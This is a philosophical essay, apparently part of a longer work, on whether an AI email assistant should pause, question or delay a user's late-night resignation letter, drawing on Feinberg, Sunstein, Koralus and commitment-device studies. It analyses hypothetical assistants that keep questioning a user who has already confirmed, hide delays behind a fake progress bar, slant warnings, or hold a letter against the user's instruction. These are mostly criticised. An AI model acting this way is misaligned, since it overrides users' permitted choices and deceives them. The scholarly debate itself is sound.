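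Setting a higher bar for voluntariness when the possible harm is greater also seems to clash with Feinberg's own account of personal sovereignty. *Feinberg's Anti-Paternalism and the Balancing Strategy* (2005) explains that he treats sovereignty as all or nothing, so the size of the harm gives nobody a reason to override a voluntary choice. It is then unclear why the size of the harm should matter to whether a choice counts as voluntary. Feinberg could answer that it affects only what it takes to show that the person has made a voluntary choice, not who has the right to decide. According to Pope, Feinberg later softened his position, and by 1988 he accepted that paternalistic reasons always have a little weight, though rarely if ever enough to override a person's autonomy.

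Richard Arneson's *Mill versus Paternalism* (1980) called Feinberg's 1971 view a "very severe hedging" of Mill's ban on paternalism. One of his worries was that Feinberg's account would treat any act based on a mistake as less than voluntary, and so leave it unprotected. Arneson thought that if the bridge in Mill's example had a clear sign reading "unsafe", nobody would have grounds to hold the traveller even briefly.

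Feinberg separates mistakes of fact from mistakes about one's own values. A diner who puts arsenic on his food because someone switched its label with the salt's isn't doing what he chose to do. But if a person misjudges what matters most to them without being misinformed or distracted, the mistake is theirs and they have a right to make it. An assistant that follows this rule will correct a user who thinks their three-month notice period is a week, but it won't challenge a user who says they won't miss the job, even if it suspects they will.

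By 2005 Arneson had changed sides and was defending hard paternalism. In *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* he argues that voluntariness matters less than soft paternalists claim. Feinberg compares a person's sovereignty to a nation's, but a nation may base its economic policy on delusions and still have the right to govern itself. By that analogy, a person should not need to choose carefully to have the same right. And if what matters is how well people's lives go, voluntariness is a poor guide, because a lucky person can live very well without ever choosing carefully and an unlucky one can choose carefully every time and still meet repeated disasters. Setting the standard for voluntariness so high that voluntary choices never turned out badly would make soft paternalism trivial as an ideal of self-determination.

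Feinberg could reply to the point about nations that other governments might also check whether a drunken minister's 1 a.m. order was really the nation's policy before acting on it. The point about luck is harder to answer on Arneson's terms, because Feinberg claimed only that voluntary choices belong to the person who makes them, not that they turn out well. Someone who thinks outcomes matter more will ask why an assistant should send a letter that it has good reason to think will make the user miserable.

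### After "yes, send it"

Under soft paternalism, once the user has confirmed the request, knowing what the letter does, the assistant has established that the choice is voluntary and must send it. Feinberg says that when a person consents again while sober, anyone who still wants to interfere can do so only on hard paternalist grounds.

Some philosophers accept those grounds. Conly (2013), in *Against Autonomy*, argues that governments should often protect people from themselves by making certain choices illegal, beginning with cigarettes. She claims that people reason badly, in ways psychologists have documented at length, and so fail to reach their own goals. She wants to help them reach those goals, not impose other people's. Telling them the facts is often not enough. Everyone knows that smoking is dangerous, and most smokers probably wish they had never started, yet about a fifth of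 American adults smoked when she was writing. She thinks it is unkind to let people suffer for such errors in the name of respecting them. Her only limit on paternalism is that it must do more good than harm, including the psychological and social harm of interfering.

She also doubts that Feinberg's distinction between voluntary and involuntary action is tenable. She thinks he defines involuntary action so broadly that it includes many people who are quite willing to do what they are doing and just aren't thinking very clearly. She also argues that there is no neutral account of what it means to be informed. People mostly "sort of know" the relevant facts. A user who says "yes, I know I'll be out of work" may have no vivid idea of what that will be like in February. Arneson argues on grounds of fairness that a ban on paternalism mainly suits those who choose well, since people who choose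 badly gain the most from paternalistic rules and also tend to be worse off already.

Conly's opening example is weaker than the rest of her case. She describes a man who is about to drink antifreeze, thinking it is a sports drink, and says she would pull his arm away even if he refused to believe her. Feinberg would also pull it away, because the man is wrong about a fact. They disagree about someone who believes the warning and still wants to go ahead.

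Conly's argument also doesn't transfer easily to an assistant. She wants elected governments to pass paternalistic laws, but she does not want individuals to interfere in each other's lives. She says that because everyone shares the same weaknesses of reasoning, those weaknesses give no group a claim to rule over the rest. That would seem to apply to an assistant's developers too. Her argument could support a law that gave employees two days to withdraw a resignation, if its benefits outweighed its drawbacks. It lends much less support to a company whose software decides, user by user, which confirmed resignation letters to send. Even by her own test, resigning is unlike smoking, because plenty of people are glad they resigned.

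An assistant can go beyond soft paternalism without refusing a request. Suppose a user confirms that they want a letter sent, and the assistant asks whether they have thought about their mortgage. They confirm again, and it asks whether they would like to talk about what happened today. Each question sounds considerate and takes seconds to answer, but the user had already confirmed the choice, so the later questions can only change their mind or wear them down. Conly observes that a tax that makes cigarettes unaffordable has the same effect as a ban. Similarly, if the user gives up at the fourth question and goes to bed, the letter goes unsent, as it would have if the assistant had refused. Asking for reasons or making the user retype the letter would be no better.

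Feinberg wanted smokers to be constantly reminded of medical facts they already knew, but those reminders differ from an assistant's repeated questions in two ways. A poster doesn't stop a smoker from lighting up, whereas the assistant won't send the letter until it stops asking. Each cigarette is also a new choice, while the user made only one decision to send the letter.

A second question is fair when something has changed or the first answer was unclear. Suppose the user says "yes, send it" about a resignation email and then adds the whole company to the recipients. The assistant may ask about the new recipients, since the user confirmed the email before adding them, but not about the resignation again.

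## The case for gentle friction, and the criticisms of nudging

Soft paternalists hold that an assistant should not slow down a user whose choice is plainly voluntary. Libertarian paternalists would let an assistant make sending a resignation letter at 1 a.m. slightly less automatic than waiting until morning, whatever the user's state of mind, as long as anyone who wants to send it now can do so with almost no trouble.

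### Somebody has to arrange the cafeteria

The view comes from the economist Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein. Their paper *Libertarian Paternalism* (2003) describes a company cafeteria director who finds that the order of the food affects what people take. She can arrange it to leave her customers best off, at random, or to make them as obese as possible. Thaler and Sunstein call the first option paternalistic because it aims to influence people's choices for their own good, but they doubt that anyone would argue for the other two.

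Employers must also choose a rule for staff who never return the pension form. In one study Thaler and Sunstein cite, initial enrolment rose from 49 to 86 percent when employees were enrolled by default but could opt out.

They count a choice as inferior if the person would change it given complete information, unlimited mental ability and full willpower. Sunstein's later test is whether people are better off "as judged by themselves". An assistant that follows it may not steer a user away from resigning because salaries are good things to have. It needs reason to think that this user, by their own values, would rather have waited. (Some critics doubt that there is an inner, fully rational self whose wishes anyone could consult.)

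Like the cafeteria director, the designer of an email agent has to choose a default. The agent can respond to "send this" by sending at once, sending after a short interval or saving a draft, and none of these settings is neutral. But this argument is weaker when the user writes "send this now", because defaults are for people who haven't chosen, and this user has said both what they want and when. A designer whose agent still offers to send the email in the morning can't justify the offer by saying that some default was unavoidable, and has to show that it helps the user.

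Thaler and Sunstein defend adding some friction even when nobody has to. For example, a cafeteria could move the desserts to another spot, so that diners have to get up again after the meal to get one. This could help diners who would eat a dessert in front of them but would be glad of a little help resisting it, although on a standard economic analysis it makes dessert-eaters worse off and nobody better off. Thaler and Sunstein think a libertarian can accept the arrangement if the desserts are easy to find.

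### When a pause counts as a nudge

*Nudge*, the 2008 book by Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, defines a nudge as something that predictably alters people's behaviour "without forbidding any options or significantly changing their economic incentive", as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A confirmation button fits this definition because the user can still send a letter with one extra click. A morning default also fits if "Send at 8:00" is already highlighted and "Send now" is next to it.

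A delay with no override is not a nudge, because it removes the option of sending now. A delay whose override is buried in a settings menu barely counts as one. For other delays the definition is vague, since it sets no threshold for a significant burden, and the same delay can be harmless to one user and do serious harm to another. Suppose a contract counts notice in whole calendar months. If the assistant holds a resignation letter from 11 p.m. on March 31 until the next morning, the user may have to work until the end of May instead of the end of April. Even the highlighted button is risky that night, because a tired user may press it without thinking about the date.

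In *Brave New World?*, Sunstein (2024) counts even "are you sure you want to?" queries and extra clicks among the barriers that a moderately paternalistic system might impose. A highly paternalistic one would forbid the choice or make it exceedingly difficult.

Many people would rather not choose, as Sunstein argues in *Forcing People to Choose Is Paternalistic*, and making them choose anyway uses up their attention. Someone who handed their email to an assistant to make fewer decisions can fairly complain if it asks them to confirm every message.

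### A sum for deciding when friction is worth it

Camerer, Issacharoff and colleagues (2003), in *Regulation for Conservatives*, defend what they call asymmetric paternalism, meaning rules that greatly help people who are making a mistake and do little or no harm to everyone else. They apply the idea to cooling-off periods, such as the American rule that gives people three business days to cancel a purchase from a door-to-door seller. The rule lets buyers who gave in to a salesman get their money back, and has very little effect on those who wanted what they bought.

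Their condition for a policy to be worthwhile is:

p × B − (1 − p) × C − I + ΔΠ > 0

With all amounts counted per person, the symbols mean:

- p is the share of people who would otherwise make a mistake.
- B is the average benefit of the policy to each of those people.
- C is its average cost to each of the others.
- I is the cost of running it.
- ΔΠ is the change in firms' profits.

An example with invented figures is a confirmation step for late-night resignation letters. One letter in 20 is a mistake, so p is 0.05. A mistake costs its sender $5,000 on average, and the step catches one mistake in ten, so B is $500. The step costs every other sender 50 cents' worth of time and irritation. Running it costs 10 cents a letter, and profits don't change. The net benefit is 0.05 × 500 − 0.95 × 0.50 − 0.10, or about $24.40 a letter. It would stay positive even if only one letter in 800 were a mistake.

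If a hold until morning that nobody can override replaced the confirmation and caught half the mistakes, B would rise to $2,500. But if one deliberate user in 20 lost $4,000 because the letter went out late, C would be $200. The result would be 0.05 × 2,500 − 0.95 × 200 − 0.10, a loss of about $65 a letter, even though the hold would catch five times as many mistakes. A visible "Send now" button would remove most of that cost. The confirmation would also lose money on pizza orders, by about 43 cents each, if a mistaken order cost $30 (making B only $3) and the confirmation's other figures stayed the same.

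A policy can have a positive sum without being asymmetric. If one late-night letter in ten were a mistake, the overnight hold would produce an average net gain of about $70 per letter, but it would still cost the other nine users an average of $200 each, which is hard to call gentle. The sum also leaves out the insult of being second-guessed, unless someone prices it and adds it to C.

Friction may also affect the wrong people. Sunstein reports that calorie labels seem to influence people with good self-control more than people who lack it. Graphic warnings on sugary drinks show a similar pattern, and the average participant in a large sample would have paid about a dollar not to see them. A confirmation step could easily work the same way, with the careful user stopping to reread the letter and the furious one clicking straight through. In that case, B would be close to zero and C would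 be unchanged.

### Influence that the user doesn't notice

Many nudges work on people who are unaware of them. In an experiment that the Stanford Encyclopedia describes, a picture of a pair of eyes above an office coffee machine led workers to pay for their coffee more often. Most of those questioned either hadn't noticed the picture or hadn't connected it with paying.

An assistant could do something similar with a covert slowdown. Suppose a user says "send it" and the assistant, judging them to be angry, shows a progress bar for 40 seconds so that they might cancel. The delay is short, but the user mistakes it for a slow connection and, as with a silently delayed letter, has no chance to object.

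Sunstein answers such worries with a transparency condition. Choice architecture, the way a designer presents options, should be open to public scrutiny, and officials who change a default should not hide the change. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that a government could meet the minimum version of this condition by announcing in advance that it would use subliminal messages. A developer could likewise mention on a help page that it "may adjust sending times to support your wellbeing", and the user watching the progress bar would be just as deceived. The notice needs to appear with the pause, as in "Holding this for ten seconds because you can't take it back. Send now?"

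Developers may take some reassurance from evidence that a nudge can work even when people know about it. In a 2014 study of choices about end-of-life care, a default was just as effective when researchers told people that it was there because defaults usually work. It is unclear whether this holds for someone in a rage.

An open question, such as "What do you want this letter to do?", largely avoids the charge of hidden influence because the user can see it and ignore it. The user may not realize that their swearing prompted the question, but the assistant could fix that by briefly explaining why it asked.

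### Steering a tired mind

A default that delays a request until morning is visible, but it works partly because people tend to accept whatever is already selected. A user who presses the highlighted button because they are too tired to read the other one hasn't really decided to wait. Hausman observes in *Banishing the inner Econ and justifying paternalistic nudges* that paternalistic nudges rely on the same mental mechanisms that cause the mistakes they are meant to correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia compares them to paying children to read. The children may at least come to enjoy books, but people who benefit from a default only learn to keep accepting defaults.

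Defenders can reply that nobody has time to deliberate about everything, and that a good enough result may justify a poor way of reaching it. Sunstein adds in *Paternalism and Behavioral Economics* that people can also choose not to choose, and that a default can respect that choice. This argument supports automatic pension enrolment well, but it is a weak justification for interfering with a resignation, which the user has actively chosen to deal with. An announced ten-second hold is less open to the objection, since it gives the user time and doesn't depend on their making an error.

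Critics also call nudges manipulative. This charge is hard to assess because philosophers disagree about what manipulation is. Defenders reply that a plain warning or an ordinary default is manipulative only if the term is defined too broadly to be useful. Public opinion may not settle the question either. In experiments by Craig Fox and David Tannenbaum, people mostly approved of nudges illustrated with policies from their own side of politics and objected to the same nudges when the examples came from the other side.

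That reply applies to a plain warning such as "This ends your job", but not to a slanted one. Suppose the assistant knows that the user earns $60,000 a year and has complained about the manager in 40 emails since January. "You are about to give up $60,000 a year" and "You have complained about your manager in 40 emails since January" are both true. An assistant that shows only the first is choosing facts for their effect, which it could avoid by showing both or neither.

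The philosophers Daniel Hausman and Brynn Welch object that nudging takes away people's control over their own choices. In a 2010 paper that Collins quotes in *Do nudges diminish autonomy?*, they accept that choices nobody has shaped may be just as badly reasoned, but they write that "calculated shaping of choices still imposes the will of one agent on another". This answers the cafeteria argument fairly directly, because nobody is using a random arrangement of food to get diners to eat anything, even though it influences them too.

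One objection is that persuasion is never purely rational either. Hausman and Welch grant that we may win people over with a soft smile rather than a sound argument, but they still see a huge difference in aim and attitude between trying to persuade someone and shaping their choice. Applying this distinction to an assistant means looking at how its designers chose the wording. If they tested 20 phrasings and kept the one after which the fewest people pressed "send", they were shaping choices, even if that phrasing was a polite open question. They would not have been shaping choices if they had kept the phrasing that left users best informed about their notice period.

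### What the designer doesn't know

The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman argue in *Escaping Paternalism* (2020) that planners can't know enough to correct people's choices. A planner would need to know what a person really prefers, how far a bias is distorting the choice, and what the person already does to compensate. For example, a user who knows they have a temper may leave a letter in the drafts folder for days to avoid sending it in haste. If they finally send it at 1 a.m., an assistant that adds a night's delay is correcting for a problem the user has already dealt with.

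One bias can also offset another. Someone too timid to resign when calm may manage it only when angry, and may be better off for having done so. Sunstein partly agrees, describing impatience as a push towards changes that people might otherwise never make, such as ending a bad relationship or changing jobs.

The objection from ignorance is strongest against the covert slowdown and the slanted warning, because an assistant that uses either is assuming that this user would do better to wait. Asking an open question requires less of an assumption and lets the user supply what the assistant doesn't know. Unlike a cafeteria director, who can't interview every diner, an assistant can ask, "Is there a reason it has to go tonight?" The assistant still has to decide when a question is worth the interruption, so asking doesn't fully solve the problem.

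Rizzo and Whitman also argue that light interventions lead to heavier ones, since they differ only in degree and there is no obvious place to stop. For example, a software team might make sending in the morning the default and find that 95 percent of users press "Send now". The team might then decide the default is too weak and make the "Send now" button smaller, then move it into a menu a few months later.

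Nudgers usually answer that people can judge each step on its merits, and that interventions should always leave an easy way to opt out. But Sunstein also says that nudgers might support mandates and bans where the evidence is very strong, which suggests that this limit can move. Thaler and Sunstein offer a better safeguard in their 2003 article. When planners can't measure welfare directly, one substitute they suggest is choosing the arrangement that the fewest people opt out of. By that measure, 95 percent pressing "Send now" is a reason to drop the default. The measure isn't conclusive, because catching one letter in time may justify thousands of extra clicks, and people may stay with a default only because they are too tired to object. Still, it would stop the team from treating every override as a sign that users need a harder push.

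### A machine that knows this user

Sunstein thinks AI could solve much of the knowledge problem. He describes "choice engines", which use information about a person to recommend what they should choose. In 2024 he told ChatGPT that he lived in a suburban house and liked large dogs, and asked which breed to get. He thought its list of eight was excellent. Choice engines could also counter present bias, the tendency to give too little weight to one's own future. Because they can treat people differently, they could help those who need it and leave everyone else alone, which calorie labels can't do.

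An assistant built this way might know that a user has regretted three of their last four late-night emails to the manager, and offer morning delivery as the default to that user only. This is the best case for gentle friction, because a larger share of the people it slowed down would have been about to make a mistake. Sunstein warns, though, that the choice engine may rely on crude cues such as age and income, that it may have biases of its own, and that its designers may want to exploit people. He wants legal safeguards against deception and manipulation. Sunstein (2026) argues in *Liberal AI* that choice engines can preserve autonomy and respect dignity if those safeguards are in place.

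Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* replies that keeping every option open is not enough. The engine is supposed to steer people towards what they would choose if they were well informed and free of bias, but it also decides what counts as a bias. It might class quitting in anger as a failure of self-control when the user sees it as self-respect. The essay predicts that people who keep following the advice will gradually adopt the engine's standards and feel that they are becoming more rational. Some of its evidence comes from schoolwork, where students using ChatGPT did 48 percent better on practice exercises and 17 percent worse on exams taken without it. This is a reason to worry about skills that people stop practising, but it doesn't show that anyone's values have changed.

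### Whether questions are any better

Philipp Koralus, a philosopher at Oxford, goes further in *The Philosophic Turn for AI Agents* (2025), arguing that nudging on the scale AI makes possible could turn soft paternalism into "a kind of soft totalitarianism". Much of his objection is to personalisation, which Sunstein counts as an advantage. If each person gets a different nudge, people can't compare them or argue about them in public, as they can with a warning label that everyone sees. A notice that the software "may contain nudges" would be about as useful as a cookie banner. He also fears that people who make most decisions through such a system will never look into the options it has ruled out, and so will learn less from experience.

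He also doubts the inevitability argument. Every choice is made in some setting, but that doesn't mean somebody designed the setting, just as not every old city had a planner. This is a fair point about choices in general, but it doesn't much help an assistant's developers, because they did design the screen.

Koralus wants assistants to behave like a good philosophy tutor, who raises the questions that matter and lets students reach their own view. He calls the goal erotetic equilibrium ("erotetic" means "about questions"). A judgement is in equilibrium if it would stay the same whichever relevant questions the person went on to consider. People can reach such a judgement quickly. Someone in a hurry who orders fish and vegetables may be choosing what they would choose after an hour's thought. If they then see a banner reading "Have you seen what's most popular today in your area?" and switch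 for fear of missing out, the new choice is less their own than the first.

On this account, a user who wants to resign at 1 a.m. already has a settled judgement if they would still resign after thinking about the bonus, the notice period and their savings. Koralus adds that people don't have to consider every question. For example, people enjoying dinner with friends don't have to consider whether there are even lovelier friends at another table. Similarly, someone who has settled on leaving doesn't obviously have to review their career for the assistant.

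However, the banner in his example is a question, and Koralus admits that a question can be as manipulative as any other rhetoric. He also accepts that the tutor's view will guide which questions come up. "How will you pay the mortgage?" and "How many more years of this do you want?" are both open questions, but they push the user in different directions. If the assistant chooses between them privately for each user, nobody can compare those choices either, so his objection to personalised nudges applies to his own proposal.

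He has three answers. The first is that the assistant must be seeking the truth and not just trying to win the user over, which is hard to check from outside. The second is that students can disagree with their tutor and often do. But an assistant that holds the letter until the discussion is over has a power over the user that no tutor has over a student. The third, and most convincing, is that users should own and control these systems and decide which communities' questions the systems draw on. That would leave the choice of questions to users, unless they just accepted the default settings.

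Without that control, one could at least check how the assistant handles the opposite request. Suppose the user has already resigned and, after a tearful call from the manager, tells the assistant at 1 a.m. to accept an offer to stay. That decision may be just as hasty. If the assistant asks three searching questions before sending a resignation and none before sending an acceptance, its questions are steering people towards keeping their jobs.

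## The case for pausing only when the user arranged it in advance

An assistant's questions can steer a user, but users can hardly object to being steered by a rule they wrote themselves. Suppose a user tells the assistant on a quiet Sunday in March, "Never let me send work email after midnight." Some weeks later, at 1 a.m., the user asks it to send a resignation letter. On this view, the assistant may hold the letter because of what the user said in March. The hour, any swearing and any forecast of regret don't matter in themselves, so without the rule the assistant should send the letter.

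### Tied to the mast

The usual model is an episode from Homer's *Odyssey* that the economist Thomas Schelling used to open *The intimate contest for self-command* (1980). The Sirens' singing lures sailors to their deaths. Ulysses wants to hear it and survive, so he has his crew plug their ears with wax, tie him to the mast and ignore him if he begs them to let him go.

Arranging a pause in advance is a form of precommitment, in which a person limits what they will be able to choose later. The philosopher Jon Elster tried to characterise precommitment in the 1979 essay *Ulysses and the Sirens* and later returned to it for a more systematic analysis (Elster, 2009, *Preface and Acknowledgments*). On Elster's account, a person has to remove an option, not just decide against it. Someone who takes a route home with no bar on it has bound themselves, because they have removed the option of stopping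 at one, which was easier than resisting it. Merely resolving to walk past the bar would not count. By this standard, the user's rule is only a resolution unless the assistant will actually withhold something.

Schelling (1982), in *Ethics, Law, and the Exercise of Self-Command*, distinguishes precommitment from ordinary planning. A traveller who expects to want to watch the late film normally books a room with a television. Another traveller with the same expectation asks for a room without one, so that they won't be able to watch it. Schelling says such people act as if two selves took turns in command, though he declines to say whether there really are two.

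Because this user explicitly consented, holding the letter does not seem paternalistic under Dworkin's definition. The assistant also only has to check the time and recognise work email, so it does not have to judge whether the user is angry or likely to have regrets.

### "Cancel that rule"

Suppose a user set a rule in March that leads the assistant to hold a letter, then tells it at 1 a.m. to cancel the rule. Consent normally lasts only until the person withdraws it, so if the assistant keeps holding the letter, it is again interfering without consent, unless the user agreed in March that it should ignore a cancellation. Schelling asks whether we must, or even may, keep a promise to frustrate someone's wishes after they have released us from it. In *Ulysses Unbound*, Pelc (2026) asks how the shipmates know which Ulysses to trust, the one who told them to tie him to the mast or the one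 who later demands to be released.

The earlier request deserves weight because the user foresaw wanting to break the rule and made it for those nights. The rule does very little if wanting to break it is enough to end it. Schelling thinks that when a friend has asked us to restrain them when they are drunk, we usually feel bound to the sober person who asked, since we will have to face that person tomorrow. He includes quitting a job among the irreversible acts we should impede when someone is drunk.

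His most vivid case is Captain Ahab in an early film of *Moby Dick*. Three seamen hold Ahab down while a blacksmith cauterises the stump of his leg. Ahab understands what is about to happen and begs them to stop, yet afterwards he seems to bear them no grudge. The case supports overriding a clear plea, but only weakly supports precommitment, because Ahab had not asked anyone to hold him down. It seems easy mainly because the untreated wound was so dangerous.

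Schelling also makes some of the best arguments for the later self. The sober self may be inhibited and never have had the courage to speak frankly about an employer. He also admits he is not impartial about people who won't get out of bed, because he writes only when he is awake. The user in March was in a similar position, resting at home on a Sunday rather than facing another morning with the manager.

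The later self may also know more. For example, another firm may have offered the user a job on condition that they resign before 8 a.m. In March the user foresaw losing their temper but not receiving this offer, and probably would not have wanted to miss out on the job because of the rule. Even without new information, the user still has the authority to change their own instructions, and anyone who works for somebody else follows the later of two conflicting orders.

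What the assistant should do therefore depends largely on what the user said in March. "Never let me send work email after midnight" doesn't mention cancellation, so the assistant should let the user cancel the rule. "Never let me send it, even if I tell you to cancel this rule" explicitly rules out cancellation, which gives the assistant some reason to hold the letter if the user's mood has changed, but less if the facts have changed.

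### Ulysses contracts in psychiatry

People with severe episodic mental illness can use a Ulysses contract, or self-binding directive, to agree while well to hospital admission or treatment in a later crisis, even if they refuse it at the time. According to *Opportunities and risks of self-binding directives*, the patient and a representative of the treatment team sign the directive, and the patient cannot revoke it in the circumstances it covers. Dutch law explicitly provides for such directives, while German law does not.

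According to *Reasons for endorsing or rejecting self-binding directives in bipolar disorder*, a study of British service users, the case for these directives rests on people's own experience of coming to harm because treatment started too late. The main worry is how clinicians who step in early can be certain that a person's capacity to decide is impaired.

A patient's capacity can determine whether their earlier consent or their later refusal counts. If illness has taken away their ability to decide about treatment, the refusal does not withdraw the consent. But not every definition of a Ulysses contract requires incapacity. *Advance directives in patients with schizophrenia* quotes one, from Claire Henderson and colleagues, that applies to "a future period of incapacity". Another, from Ryan Spellecy, also covers people who suspect that they will be unwilling to follow the treatment.

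An angry user fits only Spellecy's definition, because they can understand the letter and explain why they want to send it. *Against Ulysses contracts for patients with borderline personality disorder* describes a closer parallel, in which clinicians would usually enforce the contract when the patient is most likely still legally competent, such as when a drug addict wants to give in to a craving.

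The user's rule therefore matters in fewer cases than it first seemed to. If the user is too drunk to understand the letter, soft paternalism allows the assistant to hold it even without a rule. If the user does understand it, a competent adult is withdrawing their own instruction. The rule helps most when the assistant can't tell which is true, because it shows how this user wanted the doubt resolved. Mistakenly holding an email is also much less serious than mistakenly detaining someone in hospital, but holding an email prevents less harm too.

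### Three ways to cancel

The simplest design lets the user cancel the rule at once. The assistant asks, "You made this rule in March. Cancel it?" and sends the letter if the user says yes. The user keeps full control, and the rule becomes a reminder. But people may never restore a rule they have dropped. *State Your Intention to Steer Your Attention* (2025), which presents an AI assistant that helps people keep to their intentions online, cites research on users who weaken their behaviour-change programmes while expecting to tighten them again soon. The assistant could suspend the rule for one night instead of deleting it.

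A second design makes the cancellation take effect after a set delay. Nobody has to judge the user's state of mind, and the user can still cancel if the change of mind lasts, though a passing impulse may fade first. But if the rule blocks email only until 7 a.m., an eight-hour delay makes it impossible to cancel that night. A twenty-minute delay would give an angry user some time to calm down and still let them meet the 8 a.m. deadline.

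Under the third design, the user needs another person's agreement. Unlike a timer, a friend can listen to the user's reasons. But if the user wants to resign at 1 a.m., the friend has to be awake and will learn about the resignation. A partner who shares the mortgage also has a stake in the decision.

*Tying Odysseus to the Mast* (Ashraf, Karlan and Yin, 2006) offers some evidence on outside approval. It describes a savings account tested with a bank in the Philippines. Clients chose a date or a target sum and could not withdraw the money until they reached it. The bank made exceptions only for a medical emergency, a death in the family or a move out of the area, and required a hospital bill, a death certificate or a document from an official as proof. In the first six months, nobody used an exception.

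John (2018), in *When Commitment Fails*, reports the same for similar exceptions at another Philippine bank, although 45 percent of the people surveyed had had some kind of emergency within six months. Many of those emergencies would not have qualified for an exception, but the paperwork may have put off some people who did qualify. Requiring a third person could therefore restrict users more than they intended.

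### What happened when people bound themselves

Ashraf and colleagues surveyed 1,777 current or former clients of the bank. Staff offered the locked account to 710 of them, and 202 accepted, even though it paid the same interest as an ordinary one. After a year, average savings in the group assigned to receive the offer rose by 411 pesos (about $8) more than in a control group, a difference equal to roughly four-fifths of the average starting balance. The average gain was not significantly larger than in a group that staff had only encouraged to save, though people assigned to the offer were more likely to have increased their savings at all.

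About half of the clients who opened the account never made a second deposit. Only six of the 62 who had set a target sum reached it within the year. Many clients also wanted a weaker barrier, and 167 of them bought a locked money box from the bank. The bank kept the only key, but the box was easy to break.

Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) studied 2,000 smokers in the Philippines. Those who signed a contract paid their own money into an account for six months, then took a urine test for nicotine. They got the money back if they passed, and it went to charity if they failed. Of the 781 smokers offered the contract, 83 signed, and 66 percent of the signers failed the test.

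The offer nevertheless seems to have helped. In a surprise test at 12 months, with no deposits at stake, smokers who had received it were 3.4 to 5.7 percentage points more likely to pass than the control group, whose pass rate was between about 9 and 15 percent. Other smokers received cards with pictures of things like a blackened lung, which had no significant effect. (Karlan was president of stickK, which offers commitment contracts online, and Zinman was on its research advisory board.)

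John's experiment shows more clearly how a commitment can go wrong. Bank marketers offered 423 people an account that required regular deposits and charged a penalty, which went to charity, if they fell three deposits behind. People chose their own penalty at or above a set minimum, and 114 opened an account. The offer raised average bank savings by 429 pesos, about $10. But 63 of the 114 defaulted, and 35 of those stopped right after the opening deposit. If bad luck had caused the defaults, they would have been spread more evenly over the following months. Eighty percent had picked the minimum penalty, and John argues that people overestimated their self-control and chose penalties too small to hold them to the plan.

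A simplified version of John's model shows how this happens. A penalty D works only if

D ≥ c − β × v

Here c is the immediate loss the person feels from holding back, v is the later benefit, and β is the weight they give to later benefits at that moment (1 means full weight). Suppose holding the letter overnight feels like a $100 loss to the angry user and is worth $150 to them later. If β is 0.5 at 1 a.m., the penalty has to be at least $25. But if the user expects in March that β will be 0.6, they will think $10 is enough. At 1 a.m. they will send the letter and pay the $10, which leaves them worse off than if they had made no rule.

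Most email rules carry no fine, so a weak one would do its user little harm beyond giving them false confidence. A rule that blocks sending also differs from John's accounts because it removes the option instead of charging for it. The user doesn't need to estimate β, but they can't pay to override the rule when they have a good reason.

People may also sign up without wanting to be bound. In *Who Chooses Commitment?*, Carrera, Royer and colleagues (2019) let 1,248 gym members choose between $80 outright and $80 only if they visited often enough over four weeks. Between 32 and 64 percent took the conditional payment, depending on the number of visits required. But 27 to 34 percent also accepted conditional payments for visiting *less* than a set number of times, and about half of those who committed to more visits also committed to fewer. Telling members how much people overestimate their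 attendance made them less likely to commit to going more. By the study's estimates, people who took the contracts for more visits lost about $8 to $19 each on average.

This weakens the argument from consent. A user who ticked "hold my late-night emails" while setting up the assistant may have thought about it no more carefully than some of those gym members did. A rule that the user thought of and worded themselves is better evidence of what they want. The right strength of pause also differs between users. J-PAL (2021), a research centre, reviewed twelve randomised evaluations of commitment savings and concluded that no single product suits all savers.

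### The assistant as the mast

An AI agent could apply a more detailed rule than a locked box can, such as "hold anything I write to my manager after midnight unless she wrote first". *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) notes that AI agents could serve as credible commitment devices with complex conditions, but warns that such commitments can leave people without recourse when the stakes are high. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) raises the opposite problem, that users may get round a commitment, for example by shutting the agent down. Both papers mainly discuss commitments that agents or their users make to others. A user whose assistant is holding a resignation letter can easily send it from their own phone, so a strict rule is less dangerous in this case but also less useful.

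The assistant may also be unable to keep its promise. *Empty Commitments* (2026) examines agents that promise things they cannot do, and asks whether an agent will be running when it needs to act. An assistant might say "I'll hold your emails after midnight" in March and have no record of the conversation in April. The rule would be safer as a setting in the mail system, where the user can also check that it exists.

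Assistants could help people write such rules, but too much help may weaken people's commitment to them. *Optimized but Unowned* (2026) found in experiments that people felt less ownership of, and less commitment to, goals that a language model had written for them. The loss of ownership was about 55 percent larger among people with little confidence in their own abilities, who are the most likely to ask for help. *Supporting Effective Goal Setting with LLM-Based Chatbots* (2026) likewise found lower commitment among people who had used more elaborate chatbots, and recommends leaving the main mental work to the user. An assistant could therefore ask what the user wants to prevent and let them write the rule.

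### Users who arranged nothing

In the Philippine experiments, the share of people who accepted a commitment offered in person ranged from 11 percent for the smoking contract to 42 percent for a second account in John's study that only restricted withdrawals. Fewer users would probably think to set a rule for an assistant unprompted. Users who set no rule have not refused a pause, because some have never sent an email they regretted and others have never considered that the assistant might hold an email before sending it.

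Prior consent can make a pause legitimate, but it doesn't follow that consent is necessary. A soft paternalist can accept every rule users make for themselves and still want the assistant to ask a question when there is no rule. To show that the assistant shouldn't ask, a defender of the fourth view has to use the first view's argument that the decision belongs to the user. A developer could ask everyone at set-up whether they want late-night emails held, but would then have to decide what the assistant does for people who skip the question.

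## Is a hasty wish less the person's own?

If a user has left no instructions about late-night emails, an assistant needs another reason to delay sending their resignation letter. Soft paternalists such as Feinberg say a wish formed in a rage may be hardly more the user's own than somebody else's. But the user wrote the letter, and nobody forced them to, so it isn't obvious what it would mean for the wish to belong to anyone else.

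### Wanting to want it

The philosopher Harry Frankfurt gave the best-known answer in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971). People have desires, including desires about which of their desires they act on. *Frankfurt's Compatibilism*, by Sider, defines a first-order desire as a desire to do something, and a person's will as the desire that produces action. A second-order volition is wanting a particular desire to be one's will.

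Frankfurt's main example is a drug addict who wants the drug and hates wanting it. He sides with his desire to stay clean, so when he takes the drug anyway, he can say that "a force other than his own" moved him. Another addict, whom Frankfurt calls a wanton, can't say this because he doesn't care which of his desires wins. A third addict is glad to be one. By approving of his desire for the drug, he makes it his own, even though he couldn't resist it if he tried.

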